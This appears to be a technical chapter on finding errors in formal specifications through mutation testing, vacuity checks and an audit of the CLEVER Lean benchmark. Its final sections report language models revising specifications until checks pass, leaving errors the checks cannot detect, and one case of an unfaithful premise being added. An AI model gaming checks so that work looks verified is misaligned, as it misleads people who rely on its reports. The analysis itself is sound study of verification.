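In their experiments, GPT-4 wrote correct postconditions for up to 96% of a set of Python tasks, where "correct" means that the reference program satisfied them on all tests. The correct ones rejected up to 81% of the wrong programs on average. These figures are now mostly of historical interest as a measure of what models can do, but the generated postconditions also caught 64 real bugs from the history of large Java projects.

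One of these bugs was in a method that reverses the direction of a line in space. The method built the new line from two points, and the arithmetic left only about ten accurate digits in the direction. The error became serious far from the origin. GPT-4's postcondition required the new direction to be exactly the negative of the old one. Swapping an operator in a correct version would be unlikely to produce this bug, because the mistake is in the approach used to construct the line.

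Amaral and colleagues reduced 147 operators from tools for other languages to 30 that suit Dafny. To make the set more realistic, they then read 1,475 changes to public Dafny projects whose descriptions hinted at a bug fix, and derived ten more operators, including the swapped arguments and the wrong field in the table above. Contracts killed significantly fewer of the new mutants than of the old ones, and Amaral and colleagues take this as a reason to tailor operators to Dafny.

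Pooled over all programs, the score is 72.7% for the old operators and 66.6% for the new ones. The counts suggest that a single new operator explains this difference. It swaps neighbouring statements, which often doesn't change what the program does, and it produced about a third of the new survivors. Without it, the score for the other nine new operators is 72.8%, almost the same as for the old ones. The new operators produced 25 of the 77 mutants that revealed weak contracts, but they exposed no weak contract that the old ones missed.

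Mutation testing also relies on the "coupling effect", the hypothesis that a check that catches simple faults will also catch most combinations of them. If it holds, there is little need for mutants with several changes. Fast can make such mutants, but the number of combinations grows exponentially, and verifying s2n-tls takes tens of minutes each time. Fast therefore uses a method from fuzzing, which tests programs on a stream of altered inputs. It gives priority to mutants that cause fewer verification errors and changes those further, so that later generations come closer to passing. Ji reports mixed evidence for the coupling effect in the two codebases.

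## Mutating the specification to see whether the proof notices

Mutation testing can also change the specification instead of the program. The author makes the specification slightly stronger and reruns the same proof on the unchanged program. If the proof still passes, the program does more than the original specification requires, and a person has to judge whether the gap was intentional.

The method `CountTo` from the previous section should return n, but its contract only promises `i >= n`. The program mutant didn't expose this weakness, but changing the contract does. There are five other comparisons to try:

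| Postcondition | Compared with `i >= n` | Original proof |
|---|---|---|
| `i == n` | stronger | passes |
| `i > n` | stronger | fails |
| `i <= n` | stronger in some cases, weaker in others | passes |
| `i != n` | stronger in some cases, weaker in others | fails |
| `i < n` | stronger in some cases, weaker in others | fails |

The loop stops only when `i >= n`, and the invariant ensures `i <= n`, so Dafny can prove they are equal. The surviving mutant `i == n` is the postcondition the author should have written.

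### IronSpec's filters

IronSpec automates this procedure for Dafny. Its nine mutation operators replace elements such as comparisons, logical connectives and variable names, and it applies one operator at a time to each part of the chosen formula. Most of the mutants are useless, so Goldweber and colleagues pass them through three filters.

The first filter drops mutants that are no stronger than the original. If a program meets a specification, it also meets every weaker one, so the survival of a weaker mutant gives no information. To compare the two, IronSpec generates a lemma and asks Dafny to prove it. Here is the lemma for the sorting postcondition that only requires the output to be in order, with "at most" changed to "less than":

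```dafny
predicate InOrder(s: seq<int>) {
  forall i :: 0 <= i < |s| - 1 ==> s[i] <= s[i + 1]
}

predicate Increasing(s: seq<int>) {
  forall i :: 0 <= i < |s| - 1 ==> s[i] < s[i + 1]
}

lemma IsAtLeastAsWeak(s: seq<int>)
  requires InOrder(s)
  ensures Increasing(s)
{ }
```

The lemma is that the mutant accepts everything the original accepts. If Dafny proved it, the mutant would be equivalent to or weaker than the original, and IronSpec would drop the mutant. But the list [1, 1] is in order but not strictly increasing, so the lemma is false and IronSpec keeps the mutant.

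IronSpec compares whole specifications, not just the parts that changed. In a property of the form "if A, then B", a stronger A makes the whole property weaker, so a comparison of the old A with the new one would give the wrong answer. (The paper illustrates this with a change to B, but a stronger B makes the whole property stronger.)

The second filter drops mutants that make the specification vacuous. This matters most for specifications that describe how a system moves from one state to the next, because a mutation can make a step impossible, and then the proof passes because there is nothing left to prove. IronSpec therefore checks the mutated formula together with all the formulas that use it. The strict sorting postcondition passes this filter, since lists such as [1, 2] satisfy it.

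Finally, IronSpec runs the full proof again with the mutated specification, including all the intermediate lemmas. For the strict sorting postcondition, the result depends on the program:

| Program | Result for [2, 1, 1] | Proof with "less than" |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts correctly | [1, 1, 2] | fails |
| Sorts and removes duplicates | [1, 2] | passes, if the invariants rule out repeats |
| Always returns the empty list | [] | passes |

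To interpret a surviving mutant, the author looks at the behaviours that the original specification accepts and the mutant rejects. Here these are ordered lists with repeated elements, such as [1, 1, 2]. A sorting method should be able to return such a list, so the original was right to accept it. But the mutant's survival shows that the program never returns one, and the author can then ask why the contract allows elements to go missing.

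None of the other comparisons survives with the correct program either, although the contract still doesn't require a permutation. Changing a single symbol can't add that requirement. In the IronSpec evaluation, none of the 50 mutants of a faulty sorting specification survived with a correct program. Goldweber and colleagues attribute this to extra loop invariants in the program. The specification was one line long, which suggests it was the one above. If so, the lack of a suitable mutant explains the result equally well.

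Mutants often survive for related reasons, so IronSpec sorts the survivors by strength and shows only the strongest in each group. For `CountTo`, it would show `i == n` and hide `i <= n`. This loses little, because the stronger survivor rules out every behaviour that the weaker one does.

The filters rely on Dafny to prove the comparison lemmas. If Dafny fails to prove a true lemma, a weaker or equivalent mutant passes the filters and will probably survive the full proof as well.

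### Why the direction reverses for preconditions

A stronger precondition makes a contract weaker, so a proof that passes with the original precondition will also pass with a stronger one. Only weaker preconditions are informative, so IronSpec swaps the `requires` and `ensures` lines of the lemma and drops any mutant that is at least as strong as the original.

Suppose a method returns the largest element of a list and requires the list to have more than one element. Changing `|s| > 1` to `|s| >= 1` weakens this precondition. If the proof still passes, the method also works for one-element lists, and the author can ask whether the contract should exclude them.

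The same reversal applies to other assumptions in a proof, such as a model of what an attacker can do. The proof of QBFT, the blockchain protocol described earlier, shows that the protocol is safe if misbehaving computers take only the steps that the model allows. Restricting those steps makes the theorem weaker, so the proof should still pass. Yet IronSpec kept the mutants that restricted the attacker, even though their survival followed from logic and was not evidence of a flaw. The informative change would have been to give the attacker more power. When Goldweber and colleagues tried that by hand, the proof failed.

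### What IronSpec found

The evaluation covered 14 specifications, but the table of mutation results lists only 11. It omits TrueSAT, the Ethereum specification and Amazon's encryption library, where the sanity checker had found errors. The survivors below are those left after sorting by strength. The mutant totals and the subtotals are sums of the paper's individual results.

| Specifications | Mutants | Survivors | False alarms |
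|---|---|---|---|
| Six written for the evaluation | 537 | 31 | 0 |
| Two small faulty examples from an earlier study | 61 | 5 | 0 |
| QBFT | 276 | 14 | 11 |
| Distributed Validator | 110 | 7 | 1 |
| daisy-nfsd | 154 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 1,138 | 61 | 13 |

Goldweber and colleagues planted errors in the first six specifications and tested each faulty version with a correct program and an incorrect one. Every combination produced a useful surviving mutant except the one with the correct sorting program. No mutant survived when both the specification and the program were correct.

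Mutation testing led to the discovery of two of the ten confirmed errors in real systems, compared with five for the sanity checker and three for spec-testing proofs. One was in Distributed Validator, a protocol in which several computers share the duties of one Ethereum validator. The specification was too vague about which attestations (signed votes) a misbehaving computer could create, and Goldweber and colleagues constructed a case in which this could lead to a safety violation. The other was in daisy-nfsd, a verified file server. Its specifications for reading a file's attributes and for writing to a file would accept a program that always returns an error. The developers already knew about this problem but agreed that it was subtle.

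In the three real systems, 13 of the 25 survivors were false alarms. The overall rate is lower, 13 of 61, because it includes the planted errors. Three more of those 25, all in QBFT, concerned part of the network's state that the specification mentions nowhere else. Goldweber and colleagues call this bloat and count it as neither an error nor a false alarm.

A false alarm can still be worth investigating. All 11 in QBFT restricted the attacker, and some implied that the proof would pass with no attacker at all. Goldweber and colleagues therefore suspected that the model was already too restrictive, and they confirmed this with spec-testing proofs. The false alarm in daisy-nfsd concerned ghost state, which exists only for the proof and has no effect when the program runs.

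Finding the error in daisy-nfsd took one to two hours, including time to understand an unfamiliar system. Writing tests to investigate a surviving mutant took between tens of minutes and several hours. Concentrating on the difference between the mutant and the original helped, and for Distributed Validator it reduced a 22-line formula to a single condition. On a cluster of 21 servers, a run took a few seconds for the small examples and more than three hours for Distributed Validator.

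### Deleting a hypothesis from a theorem

A theorem has no program to compare it with, but an author can still make the statement stronger and try the proof again. The simplest way is to delete a hypothesis. Suppose someone wants to state that b − a is not negative when a ≤ b:

```lean
theorem diff_nonneg (a b : ℕ) (h : a ≤ b) : 0 ≤ b - a := by
  omega
```

The proof still works without h, which should surprise the author, since 0 − 1 is normally negative. It works because a and b are natural numbers, so the subtraction stops at zero and the conclusion is true for any two of them. If the author declares a and b as integers instead, the proof works with h and fails without it.

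In this case the surviving deletion exposed an unintended statement, but a deletion can also survive for two harmless reasons. The other hypotheses may already imply the deleted one, as when Certora's tool flags the requirement x > 2 because an earlier line requires x > 3. Or the theorem may be true more generally than the author realized, as with the linear algebra exercise that didn't need its vector space to be finite-dimensional. To tell these cases apart, the author can ask why the informal claim needs the hypothesis, then look for where the formal statement should depend on it.

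It is best to delete hypotheses one at a time and then test the deletions together. A theorem that assumes x > 3 and x > 2 and concludes that x > 1 still holds if either hypothesis is deleted, but not if both are.

A proof may fail after a hypothesis is deleted only because it refers to that hypothesis by name in a step that another proof could avoid. A counterexample to the shortened statement would show that the hypothesis is necessary, so the author can pass that statement to Plausible, Nitpick or a prover.

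An author can also strengthen the conclusion. Take the claim that if x is a non-negative real number and x² ≥ 1, then x ≥ 1. Changing the conclusion to x > 1 makes the claim false for x = 1, so the original bound can't be tightened. The strongest possible conclusion is `False`, and using it gives the vacuity check described earlier. Deleting hypotheses can't replace this check. In the vacuous theorem about natural numbers between 0 and 1, deleting either hypothesis makes the statement false, so both look necessary.

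### Finding idle hypotheses from a single proof

Deleting hypotheses one by one requires a new proof attempt for each. Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, describe a method they built into Dafny that takes less computation. To prove a goal, Dafny uses its solver to check whether all the known facts could be true while the goal is false. If this is impossible, the solver can also list a set of facts that was enough to rule it out, called an unsatisfiable core. The proof did not use any precondition missing from this list.

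Their example is a binary search whose only explicit condition is a precondition that the input is sorted. Without a postcondition, Dafny checks little more than that the program never reads outside the list. It warns that the precondition is unnecessary, because the search stays within the list even when the input is unsorted. Deleting the precondition would be the wrong fix, since the search needs sorted input to find its target. The proof doesn't need the precondition only because the contract doesn't require the search to find anything. The same analysis shows that the values in the `return` statements could be changed arbitrarily without affecting the proof.

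The method can miss unnecessary preconditions because its list may include facts that the proof could do without. Removing a logically unnecessary fact can also make verification fail, because such facts sometimes help the solver find the proof.

Tomb and Joshi ran the analysis on four Dafny codebases, three of them from public repositories, and got 707 warnings. Of these, 270 were about unnecessary preconditions or assumptions. The most significant mistake they found was instead a contradiction in the background axioms that Dafny adds to every program, which caused 69 of the warnings. Most unnecessary preconditions in working code therefore probably don't indicate a mistake. The analysis increased total verification time by 20% to 73%, mainly because of a few very hard proofs, and caused a few more proofs to fail.

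### Vacuity and coverage

Researchers in model checking developed the theory behind these checks. A standard example is the requirement that every request is eventually followed by a grant. A system that never receives a request satisfies this requirement, but not in the way its author intended.

Ball and Kupferman's *Vacuity in Testing* detects this by replacing part of the formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy. If the system still satisfies the changed formula, the replaced part made no difference, and the system satisfies the original vacuously.

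| Replacement | New requirement | What it means if the system satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| "request" becomes true | grants keep occurring forever | grants don't depend on requests |
| "grant" becomes false | no request ever occurs | the requirement never applies |

These replacements correspond to the two ways of strengthening a theorem. Replacing "request" with "true" deletes the hypothesis, and replacing "grant" with "false" is the vacuity check. Ball and Kupferman cite an earlier team's experience that about 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem. This record is much worse than the idle preconditions in Dafny suggest, perhaps because the Dafny code was already in use.

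Coverage measures which parts of the system the specification constrains, so it involves mutating the system rather than the specification. A part is covered if changing it makes the verification fail. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi point out in *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification* that removing behaviour from a system cannot make the verification fail, because a requirement that holds for every run still holds after some of the runs are removed.

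One proposal is to check whether the mutant satisfies the requirement vacuously. For example, in a system where a grant to one user must always lead to a grant to another, a mutation might remove the state in which the first user gets a grant. The requirement still holds, but only because it never applies. This shows that the requirement does refer to the removed state.

Kupferman argues in *Sanity Checks in Formal Verification* (2006) that vacuity and coverage are in many ways the same check, since both repeat the verification after a mutation. In *A theory of mutations with applications to vacuity, coverage, and fault tolerance* (2008), Kupferman, Li and Seshia studied how mutations relate to one another and used their order to improve specifications. Tomb and Joshi credit the same three researchers with showing that vacuity and coverage are dual.

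For a contract, let P be the set of the program's behaviours and S the set of behaviours the specification accepts. Verification succeeds when P is a subset of S. The gap S − P contains the behaviours that the specification accepts but the program never produces.

- A mutated specification S′ survives if P also lies inside S′. The behaviours that the mutation removed, S − S′, are then all in the gap.
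- A mutated program P′ survives if it also lies inside S. The behaviours that the mutation added, P′ − P, are then all in the gap.

Both methods therefore look for behaviours that the specification accepts but the program does not produce. One narrows what the specification accepts, and the other changes the program. In either case, the author has to decide whether the behaviours found are acceptable. If a faulty specification accepts exactly what a faulty program does, there are no such behaviours and neither method finds anything.

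### Whether to mutate the specification or the program

Goldweber and colleagues give two reasons for mutating specifications. First, specifications are shorter than programs, so they have fewer mutants. In QBFT, the formulas they mutated had between 3 and 48 lines, while the program and proof had about 15,000. Second, specifications are logical formulas, so a verifier can often determine automatically whether one is stronger than another and discard the useless mutants. Programs have no comparable filter, and more than half of the MutDafny survivors that Amaral and colleagues read were equivalent mutants.

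The filters still leave manual work. About half of IronSpec's survivors in real systems were false alarms, a similar share. But the samples are small, and the two kinds of false alarm differ. An equivalent program can never reveal an error, whereas a stronger specification reveals a real gap that may turn out to be intended.

The advantage of MutDafny's approach is that each surviving mutant is a concrete program. If a method that returns the empty list still verifies, the author can tell at once that the contract is too weak. When a mutated specification survives, the author has only a formula and must still find an input and output on which it differs from the original.

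Changing the program can also expose a missing requirement. If a sorting contract omits the permutation requirement, a mutant that returns the empty list survives, while no small change to the contract exposes the omission. In the array-intersection method, the repair is a small change to the contract, but Dafny rejects the repaired contract until the author adds an invariant. Deleting the `if` block from the program reveals the weakness immediately.

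`CountTo` shows the opposite pattern, since its invariant prevents a program mutant from exposing the weakness but lets the stronger contract pass. Mutating the specification works best when the proof establishes more than the contract states. When the invariants are no stronger than the contract, the author is more likely to learn something by mutating the program.

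## Which specification errors these checks miss

Measuring how many errors a check misses requires a set of specifications whose errors are already known. The closest to this is CLEVER, the collection of 161 programming tasks with Lean specifications on which LeetProof's developers tried their tests. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited every entry and judged 80 of the reference specifications to be flawed. LeetProof's tests had flagged 18 entries, and another automatic test had flagged 10.

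### How the audit worked

Sosso and colleagues used three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Each agent read a task's English description, wrote its own specification, and tried to prove in Lean that it was equivalent to the reference specification. If the two differed, the agent had to decide whether one was wrong or both were reasonable readings of the task, and support its answer with an argument or a counterexample. The agents also wrote programs and tried to verify them against the reference specifications.

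The figure of 80 comes from the researchers' inspection of the Claude agent's runs. CLEVER's developers then reviewed the findings entry by entry and accepted all of them. While inspecting Claude's results, the researchers found that entry 160 was also flawed. Claude had proved its own specification equivalent to the reference there, but only because of a faulty helper function. The other two agents' results were not used in the count, but between them they reported the reference as wrong in 77 of these 81 entries.

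The audit may still have missed some errors, because an equivalence proof shows only that two specifications agree. In three cases, GPT-5.4 or Kimi wrote a specification with the same error as the reference and proved the two equivalent. Claude had noticed these errors, but the audit would have missed any error that all the agents shared with the reference.

### How far the counts overlap

The entry numbers that Feng and colleagues published for LeetProof's 18 findings make a direct comparison possible:

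| Entries flagged by LeetProof's tests | Number | Verdict in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 24, 27, 68, 69, 79, 84, 88, 156, 161 | 10 | flawed, and too weak in both accounts |
| 94 | 1 | flawed, and incorrect in both accounts |
| 44, 49, 89 | 3 | flawed, but with a different defect |
| 29, 30 | 2 | two defensible readings |
| 96 | 1 | sound |
| 9 | 1 | not listed as flawed (the tests had found a bug in the reference program) |

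The tests flagged 14 of the 80 flawed references, or 18%, and identified the same kind of defect in 11. LeetProof's developers could convert only 104 of the 161 specifications into a testable form, so neither number is a proper detection rate. The 57 specifications left out could all have been flawed, so the tests covered between 23 and 80 of the flawed references. They flagged between 18% (14 of 80) and 61% (14 of 23) of those they covered.

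Entry 96 may be an error that the audit missed. GPT-5.4 also flagged this reference as faulty, but Sosso and colleagues treat that as a false alarm because GPT-5.4 later verified a program against the same reference. That verification is little evidence that the reference is correct, since a specification that is too weak is easy to satisfy.

The 10 flagged entries come from *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to prove programs correct in Lean. Before attempting a proof, the system uses Plausible to look for an input on which the program violates its specification. CLEVER has few reference programs in Lean, so the team had GPT-5.2 write the programs and checked them by hand. A counterexample could therefore come from a mistake in the program or in the specification. Even if all 10 came from flawed specifications, the test would have found only 12.5%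 of the 80.

This test also detects a different kind of error. It misses specifications that are too weak, because a correct program satisfies them. Most of LeetProof's 18 findings were specifications of this kind, so the two counts can't be compared as scores on the same task.

In the audit, Claude tried to verify programs against the 81 flawed entries. It reported a problem with the specification in 44 cases but verified a program in 34. Those 34 included 13 of the 17 entries with errors that typically weaken a specification, but only 21 of the other 64. Comparing each reference with a second specification exposed far more errors than trying to prove a program correct.

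### Twelve kinds of error

Sosso and colleagues had Claude sort the errors into 12 types. The numbers below add up to 85 because five entries have two types of error. The last column gives a test that would have exposed the example.

| Error | Entries | Example | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning | 21 | 94: picks the smallest prime instead of the largest | a right output |
| "And" confused with "if … then" | 15 | 49: requires p to be positive instead of assuming it | the input p = 0 |
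| Missing parentheses | 12 | 93: accepts an unchanged text where letters should change case | a wrong output |
| Missing requirement | 8 | 138: counts 0 as a positive even number | a wrong output |
| Condition extends to invalid inputs | 7 | 67: accepts no output if the input text is malformed | a malformed input |
| Missing special case | 4 | 5: adds a separator after the only element of a list | a one-element list |
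| Natural-number arithmetic | 4 | 153: turns every negative score into 0 | two negative scores |
| Default for a missing element | 4 | 66: reads a first character from an empty string | the empty string |
| Wrong number type | 3 | 151: treats every number as even | an odd number |
| "Or" that is always true | 3 | 161: joins two "if … then" rules with "or" | a wrong output |
| "There exists" that is trivially true | 2 | 34: lets the empty list pass | a wrong output |
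| Requirement too strict | 2 | 71: allows too little rounding error | a right output |

Missing parentheses can make a specification accept everything. Suppose an author wants a function that halves even numbers and sends every odd number n to 3n + 1:

```lean
def Step (n r : Nat) : Prop :=
  n % 2 = 0 → r = n / 2 ∧ n % 2 = 1 → r = 3 * n + 1
```

In Lean, ∧ binds more tightly than →, so "n is even → r = n/2 ∧ n is odd → r = 3n + 1" means "if n is even, then if r = n/2 and n is odd, r = 3n + 1". Since n can't be both even and odd, the formula is true for every n and r. Testing it with a wrong output, such as r = 37 for n = 4, exposes the mistake, but testing it with correct outputs can't, because the formula should accept those.

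The "and" in entry 49 has the opposite effect. The task asks for a remainder modulo p, and the author meant to constrain the result only when p is positive. But the specification says "p > 0 and the result is correct" instead of "if p > 0, the result is correct", so it rejects every output when p = 0. No program can satisfy it on all inputs, even though it accepts exactly the correct results when p is positive. A search that includes p = 0 finds the error with any program.

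A correct output exposes an error in meaning only for some examples. Entry 47 asks for the median of a list, but for lists of even length the reference requires the value halfway between the smallest and largest elements. For [1, 2, 3, 4], both values are 2.5. For [1, 2, 3, 10], the median is still 2.5, but the reference requires 5.5.

Of the 80 flawed references, 48 contain mistakes in how the author used Lean, such as missing parentheses or a default value. Sosso and colleagues argue that property-based testing combined with an AI reviewer could catch such errors when someone writes the specification. However, LeetProof's tests flagged only 9 of these 48 entries (19%) and 5 of the other 32 (16%). The tests used CLEVER's test cases, and many of the mistakes appear only on inputs such as 0 or an empty list. In 13 entries, the audit describes the reference as unsatisfiable, often only for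 such inputs.

### Equivalence proofs between impossible specifications

CLEVER accepts a new specification if someone proves it equivalent to the reference. Let P(f, x) mean that program f meets the new specification on input x, and Q(f, x) that it meets the reference. The theorem to prove is

for every f: (P(f, x) for every x) ⟺ (Q(f, x) for every x).

If each specification is impossible to satisfy on at least one input, both sides of the equivalence are false for every program, so the equivalence holds even if the specifications have nothing else in common. For example, suppose P is "p > 0 and the result is 2ⁿ mod p" and Q is "p > 0 and the result is 37". No program can satisfy either one when p = 0, so the equivalence holds, although the two specifications never accept the same result when p is between 1 and 37.

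Claude proved two such equivalences, for entries 67 and 160, and CLEVER's scoring accepted both. Requiring P(f, x) ⟺ Q(f, x) for each input separately would rule out the example above, because the two sides differ at p = 5. Another solution is to require a program that verifiably meets each specification. Neither solution prevents a model from reproducing the reference's error.

### Tasks with two defensible readings

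In 13 entries, the audit found no fault with the reference, but none of Claude's specifications matched it. Entry 30 asks for the positive numbers in a list. The reference accepts them in any order, while Claude required their original order. LeetProof's tests flagged this entry as too weak because it also accepts a reordered list, but someone still has to decide whether the order should matter.

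The task in entry 32 is to find a root of a polynomial, and the answer must be a rational number. The agents required an exact root, as the description suggests, but the only real root of x³ + 2 is irrational. The reference accepts an approximate root, which makes the task possible, although the description doesn't mention approximation.

Sosso and colleagues assigned 142 causes to the mismatches across all of Claude's runs. Just over half of these, 73, involved which inputs count as valid or how to treat edge cases. More detailed instructions reduced the number of Claude's own faulty specifications from 10 to 2, but increased the mismatches from 22 to 31. When Claude tried to write a specification for every reasonable reading of 105 tasks, it produced 290 specifications, but only 15, for 11 tasks, matched the reference.

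The line between an error and a defensible reading is also unclear. GPT-5.4 called five of the 13 references wrong. The audit is inconsistent about entry 27, which asks for text with upper and lower case swapped. The reference requires only that each character have the opposite case, so it accepts "aBCDE" for "Hello". Sosso and colleagues count this among the 80 errors, yet elsewhere describe it as an uncommon but defensible reading.

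### Errors that leave no counterexample

A true statement has no counterexample, even if it describes the wrong problem. Entry 114 asks for the smallest sum of a subarray, which is a run of neighbouring elements. Its reference uses Lean's `List.sublists`, which also includes selections that skip elements. For [−5, 3, −2], the smallest subarray sum is −5, but skipping the 3 gives −7. A program that returns −7 meets the specification, and a proof of its correctness is valid. The test [−1, −2, −3] wouldn't reveal the mistake, since the answer is −6 either way.

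Tests won't help if the author has also misunderstood the task, because the author will write −7 as the expected output. The same problem arises when one language model writes both the specification and the tests, as with the overly strict specifications that passed LeetProof's checks. Tests from another source can expose the mistake. In entry 95, which asks whether all the keys of a dictionary are in the same case, the reference counts keys made of digits as both upper and lower case. GPT-5.4 first made the same mistake in its own specification, but found it in a later run that supplied CLEVER's test cases.

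A formal specification can also state only a special case of the intended claim. Suppose someone means to state that every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 is bounded, but formalizes it only for polynomials. The formal statement is true because the general one is, so it has no counterexample. If "f is a polynomial" appears as a hypothesis next to "f is continuous", deleting it and finding that the proof still works would reveal the restriction. But if the specification declares f to have the type of polynomials, there is no hypothesis to delete, so this check misses the restriction.

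Library conventions can make a formula true when the informal claim is false or meaningless. Lean requires every function to return a value, so its mathematical library assigns one where ordinary mathematics has none. For real numbers, x/0 is 0, and the integral of a function that isn't integrable is also 0. For example, the area under 1/x between 0 and 1 is infinite, but Lean's integral is 0.

Suppose an author wants to state that a function f has a finite integral of at most 5 and writes only

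∫₀¹ f(x) dx ≤ 5.

In Lean, f(x) = 1/x satisfies this formula. If the formula is the conclusion of a theorem, the theorem is weaker than the author intended, and a proof may succeed only because the integral doesn't exist. A search for counterexamples finds nothing, since the formal statement is true. The author has to add that f is integrable.

If the same formula is a hypothesis, the theorem covers more functions than intended and may be false, in which case a disproof could reveal the problem. The convention for division likewise made the earlier claim about n/n false at n = 0, but it makes "the average of these scores is at most 10" true of an empty list, whose average Lean would compute as 0/0 = 0. An author can find such errors by testing the formula on objects it should reject, such as 1/x.

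For some statements, nobody can determine whether they are true. Entry 123 asks for numbers in a Collatz sequence, which repeatedly applies the halving and 3n + 1 rules from the example above. Whether the sequence always reaches 1 is an open problem, and verifying a program against this specification would essentially require solving it. Sampling finds no counterexample, and a prover is unlikely to prove or disprove the statement.

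### What each check can catch

The table below shows how the checks handle each class of error. "Caught" means that a careful run normally exposes the error. "Sometimes" means that the result depends on which inputs, outputs or changes the author tries. "Missed" means that the check cannot reveal the error. These ratings follow from how the checks work, and nobody has measured them all. For a theorem, testing outputs means trying its definitions on examples with known answers.

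| Error | Counterexample search or disproof | Checking the hypotheses | Right and wrong outputs | Mutating the program or specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails for many ordinary inputs | caught | missed | caught | missed |
| Fails only in rare or infinite cases | sometimes | missed | sometimes | missed |
| Hypotheses contradict each other | missed | caught | caught | sometimes |
| No acceptable output for some input | sometimes | missed | sometimes | missed |
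| Requirement too strict | sometimes | missed | sometimes | missed |
| Missing requirement | missed | missed | sometimes | sometimes |
| Special case instead of the general claim | missed | missed | sometimes | sometimes |
| Two defensible readings | missed | missed | sometimes | sometimes |
| True statement about the wrong notion | missed | missed | sometimes | missed |
| Library convention makes the statement true | missed | missed | sometimes | missed |
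| Misreading that the tests share | missed | missed | missed | missed |

Mutation testing misses the errors in the first two rows because it starts from a successful proof, and a false statement can't be proved. Output testing covers the most error classes, but only because a person supplies the correct answers, so its results are no better than that person's understanding of the task.

### How many passing specifications are still wrong

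Consider a hypothetical collection of 100 specifications, of which 20 are wrong. A check flags 8 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 4 of the good ones:

| | Flagged | Passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Right | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Two thirds of the flagged specifications are wrong, so the check is useful for deciding what to read first. But 12 of the 88 specifications that pass (13.6%) are also wrong. A randomly chosen specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, so passing the check reduces that chance by only about a third.

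A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If it also detects 40% of wrong specifications, independently of the first, it will flag about 5 of the 12 that the first missed. If it misses the same kinds of error as the first, it will flag none of them.

In CLEVER, the initial error rate was much higher. The audit considers the references flawed in 50% of all entries. Removing the 18 entries that LeetProof flagged would leave 143, of which 66, or 46%, have flawed references according to the audit. An author who treated the remaining entries as checked would therefore have gained very little. Some of those entries were never tested, but a user who saw only the list of flagged entries wouldn't know which.

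The error rate before any check varies between collections. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected the vericoding benchmark by hand, they found about 9% of specifications too weak and judged about 15% to be poorly translated. They had already used a language model to compare each translation with its source, partly to catch attempts to make a task trivial, for example by replacing a postcondition with "true". They attributed the specifications with trivial solutions to translations that lost information and to human-written originals that never captured the whole task, an omission that a faithful translation can't repair.

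These rates aren't directly comparable with the 50% in CLEVER. The 9% comes from a sample of verified programs, and no program can be verified against a specification that is impossible to satisfy. Many of CLEVER's errors are of that type.

### Revising a specification until it passes

Language models often use a check's results to revise their specification until it passes. Any errors that remain are ones the check can't detect.

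Suppose a model revises the 12 flagged specifications from the hypothetical collection. Each revision has a one-half chance of being right and passing, a one-quarter chance of being wrong but passing, and a one-quarter chance of being flagged again. The model keeps revising each specification until it passes. On average, 8 of the 12 end up right and 4 end up wrong but passing.

All 100 specifications now pass, and 16 of them are wrong. The number of wrong specifications has fallen from 20 to 16, but their share among those that pass has risen from 13.6% to 16%. Running the check again would find none of the 16 errors, so the 100% pass rate doesn't show that the specifications are correct.

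The 4 good specifications that the check flagged also went through revision, and some of them probably became wrong. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, analyse this process mathematically. Let w be the share of tasks for which a revision process returns a wrong result that passes, and c the share for which it returns a right one. Now add a check that misses a share m of those wrong results and rejects a share f of the right ones. If the sequence of candidate specifications stays the same, the new share w′ of wrong results that pass satisfies

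m · w ≤ w′ ≤ w + c · f.

In the hypothetical collection, w is 0.20 and c is 0.80 before the check. The check misses 12 of 20 wrong specifications, so m is 0.6, and rejects 4 of 80 right ones, so f is 0.05. The new share must lie between 0.12 and 0.24, which includes the 0.16 above. In the worst case, all 12 flagged specifications (8 wrong and 4 right) end up wrong, and the check increases the number of wrong specifications from 20 to 24. In practice, a model also changes its candidates in response to the check, which the formula doesn't cover.

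Xu and colleagues tested their theory on a system that revises formalizations using a proof checker and several language-model judges. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics problems, 81% of the final formalizations passed every check. Another language model judged about one in nine of these (9% of the total) to be wrong. The real share is probably higher, because that model missed 72% of the formalizations that human annotators marked as unfaithful.

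The researchers traced 13 cases in which a revision changed a formalization that had preserved the source's meaning into one that didn't. In 10 of them, the judges flagged no new problem. In the other three, the system kept the revision because it improved the proof checker's result, in two cases despite a judge's warning. One revision, meant to repair a chain of reasoning, added the premise that x is human, which the source didn't state. The judge that compares each formal statement with the source didn't flag it.
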